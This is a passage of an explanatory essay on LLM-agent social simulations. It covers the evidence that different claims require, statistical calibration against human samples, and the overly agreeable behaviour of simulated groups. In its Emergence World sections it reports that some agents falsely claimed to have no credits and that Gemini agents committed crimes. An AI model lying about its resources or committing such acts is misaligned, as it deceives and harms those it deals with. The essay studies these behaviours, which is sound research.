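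- **Religion.** Priests had to travel to reach other towns, so space very probably slowed the spread of the vocabulary. It had no bearing on whether the agents believed any of it.

Scarcity mattered most in Emergence World, where agents needed credits to stay alive and some pretended to have none. Scarcity doesn't require a map, since Hansen and colleagues created it in a world built around exam questions. But Emergence World also tied survival to a place, because agents could recharge only at home. Akkil and colleagues report that at least three agents visited 88 percent of the buildings in the Claude world over the whole run, but only 24 percent in the GPT-5-mini world, where all the agents died within a week. The GPT-5-mini agents may have neglected their energy or been bad at getting to the right place. Letting them recharge anywhere would help to distinguish these explanations.

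But a text-only version isn't a neutral baseline. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that what agents can observe, whether they act in turn or at the same time, and what feedback they get can each change the outcome. If a group chat and a town gave different results, the cause could be that every agent in the chat read every message, rather than that the chat had no physical layout.

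A fairer comparison would run three versions of Smallville: the ordinary town, a version without a map where the same pairs of agents talk at the same times as in the town, and a version without a map that pairs agents at random. If the invitation spread equally far in the first two and differently in the third, the map would matter because it decides who meets whom. If the first two differed, something else about being in a place would be affecting the agents, such as what they see as they move around. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, ten two-day runs of each version would cost about $250.

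## What evidence each kind of claim needs

Ten runs of Smallville with its map and ten without would show whether the map changes how far an invitation spreads among agents running on GPT-6 Luna, but not whether people in a real town pass on news differently from people in a group chat. The table lists five kinds of claim, from weakest to strongest, using as the example the invented village where thirty agents farm around a shared well and set up a levy.

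| Claim | In the village | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The platform can run this | Thirty agents can farm, talk and fill a common store for ten days | One complete run, with the number of model calls per agent and of replies that failed |
| These rules suffice to produce this pattern | A levy can arise although no prompt mentions taxes | One run to show that it can happen, more to show how often, and a check that no prompt or scoring rule fixes the result |
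| This change caused that difference among these agents | Agents pay less when nobody can see who has paid | Several runs per condition that differ in one thing, and the same result with other wordings |
| Deployed AI agents would do this | Purchasing agents from different companies would pool money for a shared service | The same result with the models, prompts and tools in actual use |
| People would do this | Farmers would pay less if nobody could see who had paid | Data from people on the same outcome, preferably in cases the model cannot have read about |

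A stable total isn't enough to support a claim about causes. Suppose 24 of the 30 agents pay in every run, but a different 24 each time, some out of fear of gossip and others because a friend asked. The payment rate is stable, but no single explanation holds across runs. Ye and colleagues similarly warn that simulated echo chambers can look the same from run to run while the agents move between clusters. They ask researchers to state the claim first, then list which changes should and shouldn't affect it, and finally label it robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation, or inconclusive.

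An experiment in a game world can support a claim about deployed agents without supporting one about people, and vice versa. The claim about deployed agents is easier to test, because a researcher can copy a company's agent exactly, including its model, prompts and tools, but can't copy a person. The test should leave out anything the agent wouldn't encounter in real work, such as Emergence World's notices that theft is a crime. A claim about "LLM agents" in general also needs tests on several model families.

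### Making simulated people look like real ones

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish two ways of using simulated people as evidence about real ones. In one, which they call heuristic, researchers compare agents with people where human data exist and adjust the prompts or train the model until the results look alike. They then use the agents alone where no human data exist. Smallville's believability rankings and AgentSociety's matches with the direction of human results are evidence of this kind.

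*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits each simulated answer into three model calls. The first turns a participant's profile into scores for traits such as aversion to uncertainty, the second infers how a person with those traits would feel in the situation, and the third makes the decision. Across four models, this method came closer to published human results than simpler prompts did. But those results come from two sets of classic experiments from the early 1990s. The prompts left out the results, but the models were very probably trained on text that describes them.

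A model that predicts people well can still give wrong estimates. For example, if supporters of two parties both give an average of $20 to a charity, a model that overestimates one party's gifts by $2 and underestimates the other's by $2 will get the overall average right but show a $4 difference that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a computer experiment in which labels that were 90 percent accurate gave an estimate that was off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent intervals around such estimates contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

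Agents can safely replace people only if the model did not train on the situations under study and its errors do not distort the quantity researchers want to estimate. Researchers can establish the first condition by checking open training data or by studying events after the model's cutoff. The second is much harder to establish, because a researcher who knew enough to show that the errors were harmless would have little need for the simulation.

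### Correcting a simulation with a human sample

The other approach, statistical calibration, accepts that the model is wrong and measures by how much. The best-known version is prediction-powered inference. Researchers ask a sample of real people a question, have the model predict the answers of those same people, and then have it predict the answers of many others from the same population. The estimate is

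corrected mean = people's mean − λ × (model's mean for the same people − model's mean for the others)

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the model gets, and researchers choose it to make the estimate as precise as possible. When λ is 0, the model has no effect on the estimate.

Suppose researchers want to know how many of 100 credits the average villager would put into a common store. They ask 200 villagers, who give 38 on average. The model predicts 55 for those 200 and 52 for 5,000 others. With λ at 1, the corrected mean is

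38 − 1 × (55 − 52) = 35

The model overestimates the 200 villagers by 17 credits. Subtracting 17 from its prediction of 52 for the others also gives 35. The estimate falls from 38 because the model predicts that the 200 are slightly more generous than the rest of the population.

The table adds 95 percent intervals, assuming a standard deviation of 25 credits for real answers and 12 for the model's predictions, and a correlation of 0.5 between them. With these figures, the best λ is almost exactly 1.

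| Source | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people | 38 | 34.5 to 41.5 |
| 5,000 simulated people | 52 | 51.7 to 52.3 |
| Both, with the correction | 35 | 32.0 to 38.0 |

The simulation alone gives by far the narrowest interval, and it is wrong. More simulated people would only narrow it further around the wrong number. The correction removes that bias, but the gain in precision is modest. With the best λ, the combined data are worth as much as

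n ÷ (1 − r² × N ÷ (n + N))

real people, where n is the number of people, N the number of simulated ones, and r the correlation between predictions and answers. Here that is 263, so the 5,000 simulated villagers add as much as 63 real ones. A million would add 67.

Gains in practice have been smaller. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. For a simple mean, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between simulated and human decisions. Two social surveys with 100 human answers gained up to 14 percent. Gains are limited partly because people often answer the same question differently when asked again. Researchers also need enough human data to estimate the model's error reliably, and that much data may answer the question without any simulation.

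The formula also treats each answer as a separate observation, which suits surveys but not simulated towns, because residents of a town influence one another. For a claim about whole villages, n has to be the number of real villages and N the number of simulated ones. Nobody has data from 200 real villages that have just been offered a levy, so small laboratory groups are more realistic. Researchers could have 40 groups of eight people play a game about a shared resource, simulate the same 40 groups and 1,000 more, and correct the group results. None of the simulated societies in Smallville, Project Sid, AgentSociety or Emergence World has a human sample of this kind.

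### Supporters and critics

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the most optimistic case in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They list five problems that they think researchers can work on: agents vary too little, misrepresent particular groups, try too hard to please, reach humanlike answers by unhumanlike means, and may fail in unfamiliar situations. Their remedies include giving the model transcripts of long interviews instead of a few demographic facts, and asking it to predict people's responses as an expert instead of playing a person.

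The strongest evidence that Anthis and colleagues cite is a test on 70 preregistered experiments with representative American samples. GPT-4's predictions of the effects correlated at 0.91 with the real ones, after an adjustment for measurement error. Laypeople making the same predictions reached 0.84, so most of the effects were fairly easy to guess. Anthis and colleagues point out that the study didn't report how well GPT-4 did on the effects that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

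*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) is a critical review of 35 studies. Larooij and Törnberg look for a comparison that tests the mechanism being modeled, evidence from human data, and results from more than one run. In many studies, the comparison doesn't test the mechanism. A simulation of how a feed algorithm affects users, for example, should reproduce when people share posts, but researchers often check whether the posts read like real ones instead. The preprint of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling*, adds that most of the studies relied on a single run.

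Larooij and Törnberg also argue that simulations with LLM agents are too complicated to serve as explanations, as simple models like Schelling's can. They also consider them too poorly tested so far to be trusted for their accuracy, as carefully calibrated models can be. But they still think validation is possible, and see it as progress that about half the studies compared their results with some outside data.

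The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because they mostly write about different things. The supporters' best results come from predicting how individual people answer questions. Larooij and Törnberg excluded such studies, including Park's simulation of interviewed people, because their agents don't influence one another. A model could predict individual answers well and still produce unrealistic towns, because agents in a town pass their small errors on to one another.

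Researchers disagree about using simulations for pilot studies. Anthis and colleagues consider them good enough already, since a false lead does little harm at that stage. Hullman and colleagues also see less risk there but doubt that simulations save much effort. They cite a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects, but also found significant effects in up to 83 percent of the cases where people had shown none. Suppose a lab has 100 ideas, of which 10 are true. At those rates, a simulation would support about 8 of the true ideas and 75 of the false ones, so a supported idea would be no more likely to be true than one chosen at random. These are the highest rates among the models tested, and some of the "false" effects may be real ones that the human studies missed. Still, a lab should check how often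 its simulation finds no effect before using it to filter ideas. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than a yes-or-no test.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* takes the middle position that the claims a simulation can support depend on how much its agents vary. Of 21 studies it reviews, fewer than half checked this variation, and most of those found less than among people. In one game, each player picks a number from 11 to 20 and receives that many points, plus 20 more for picking exactly one below the opponent. Anthis and colleagues report that people's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while the language models nearly always picked 19 or 20.

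The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 why variety can matter more than the average. Suppose 100 people will each join a riot once enough others have joined, and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, which brings in the second, and soon all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead had the average threshold, about 50, nobody would start. A simulation whose agents all behave like an average person could therefore be badly wrong about a town's riots, strikes or tax revolts. When agents vary too little, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* recommends making claims only about broad patterns in the whole group.

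### Simulated groups are too agreeable

LLM agents also differ from people in a consistent direction. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families hold conversations in chatrooms of two to eight agents, each with a social role. They compared these with human chats on several measures:

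- Consecutive messages were more alike in meaning than in human chats, for every model, and the conversations became more repetitive as they went on.
- Topics from the first few messages dominated the rest of the conversation more than they do among people. Two models that reason before answering were less prone to this.
- The tone was more positive, as scored by a standard sentiment program.
- When the models invented the roles themselves, 27 to 62 percent were professionals such as engineers and teachers, compared with about 10 percent of the world's workers. Farm and elementary workers make up 40 percent of the real workforce but at most 6 percent of the invented one.

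Bian and colleagues trace part of this to the training text. Professionals account for about half of the mentions of occupations in a large collection of books. The models' later training as helpful assistants probably adds to their politeness.

The study has no map, and none of its measures directly shows whether agents give in when they should refuse. The human chats come from data sets of conversations between paid strangers, who were probably politer than people arguing about taxes at a market. The gap between agents and real villagers may well be larger than the one measured.

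Agents in Smallville, Project Sid and AgentSociety showed the same tendency to be agreeable. Anthis and colleagues note that GPT-4 is more trusting than people in economic games, and becomes even more trusting when told that it needs to trust the other player. But agreeableness depends on the model and the prompt, as the crimes committed by Gemini agents in Emergence World show.

Because the model tends to agree to requests, agreement in a simulated village is weaker evidence about people than refusal. If thirty agents accept a levy, that may only show how agreeable the model is. If they reject it, the model has gone against this tendency, provided that the agents were able to collect a levy at all. Researchers could measure the bias by comparing how often people and agents refuse the same unwelcome request.

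### How far each society gets

Each row compares the strongest claim that researchers made for a society with the strongest kind of claim that its evidence supports.

| Society | Strongest claim | What the evidence supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville | Agents behave believably, alone and as a group | These rules suffice | The party took place in the original run and in all three later runs without an epidemic, but nobody reran the town with part of the agents removed. |
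| Project Sid, jobs | Agents specialize on their own | These rules suffice | Varied jobs appeared in three villages, but the ablation also removed an unknown amount of prompt text. |
| Project Sid, taxes | Agents follow laws and change them under social influence | This change caused that difference | With the constitution frozen, the same campaigns left payments unchanged over four runs. |
| Project Sid, religion | A religion spreads through a society of 500 | The platform can run this | The count of converts could only rise, and it included agents who mentioned the religion to reject it. |
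| AgentSociety | The platform captures human behavior and its mechanisms | People would do this, for daily movement only; these rules suffice, for the social experiments | The movements came close to those of 169 real residents, but the social results mostly match only in direction, and a model could have guessed them. |
| Emergence World | The tendency to commit crimes comes from the model and not the environment | These rules suffice | Each world has one published run, and the prompts reward dominance. |

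Some narrower claims have stronger support. Smallville's interview study supports a causal claim about how believable the agents' answers are, and Project Sid's large world supports the claim that its rules are enough to spread a vocabulary, though not necessarily a belief.

Of these projects, only AgentSociety has evidence about people that goes beyond qualitative resemblance, and that evidence covers only where Beijing residents go and the order in which they do things.

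Emergence World needs the least additional evidence to support a stronger claim, because the company already has other runs of each world that it could publish. Those runs might show that changing the model changes the amount of crime in this town. A claim about deployed agents would need a different test, in which the same models do ordinary work with ordinary tools. False claims of poverty, like those the Claude agents made, would be a good behavior to look for in that test.
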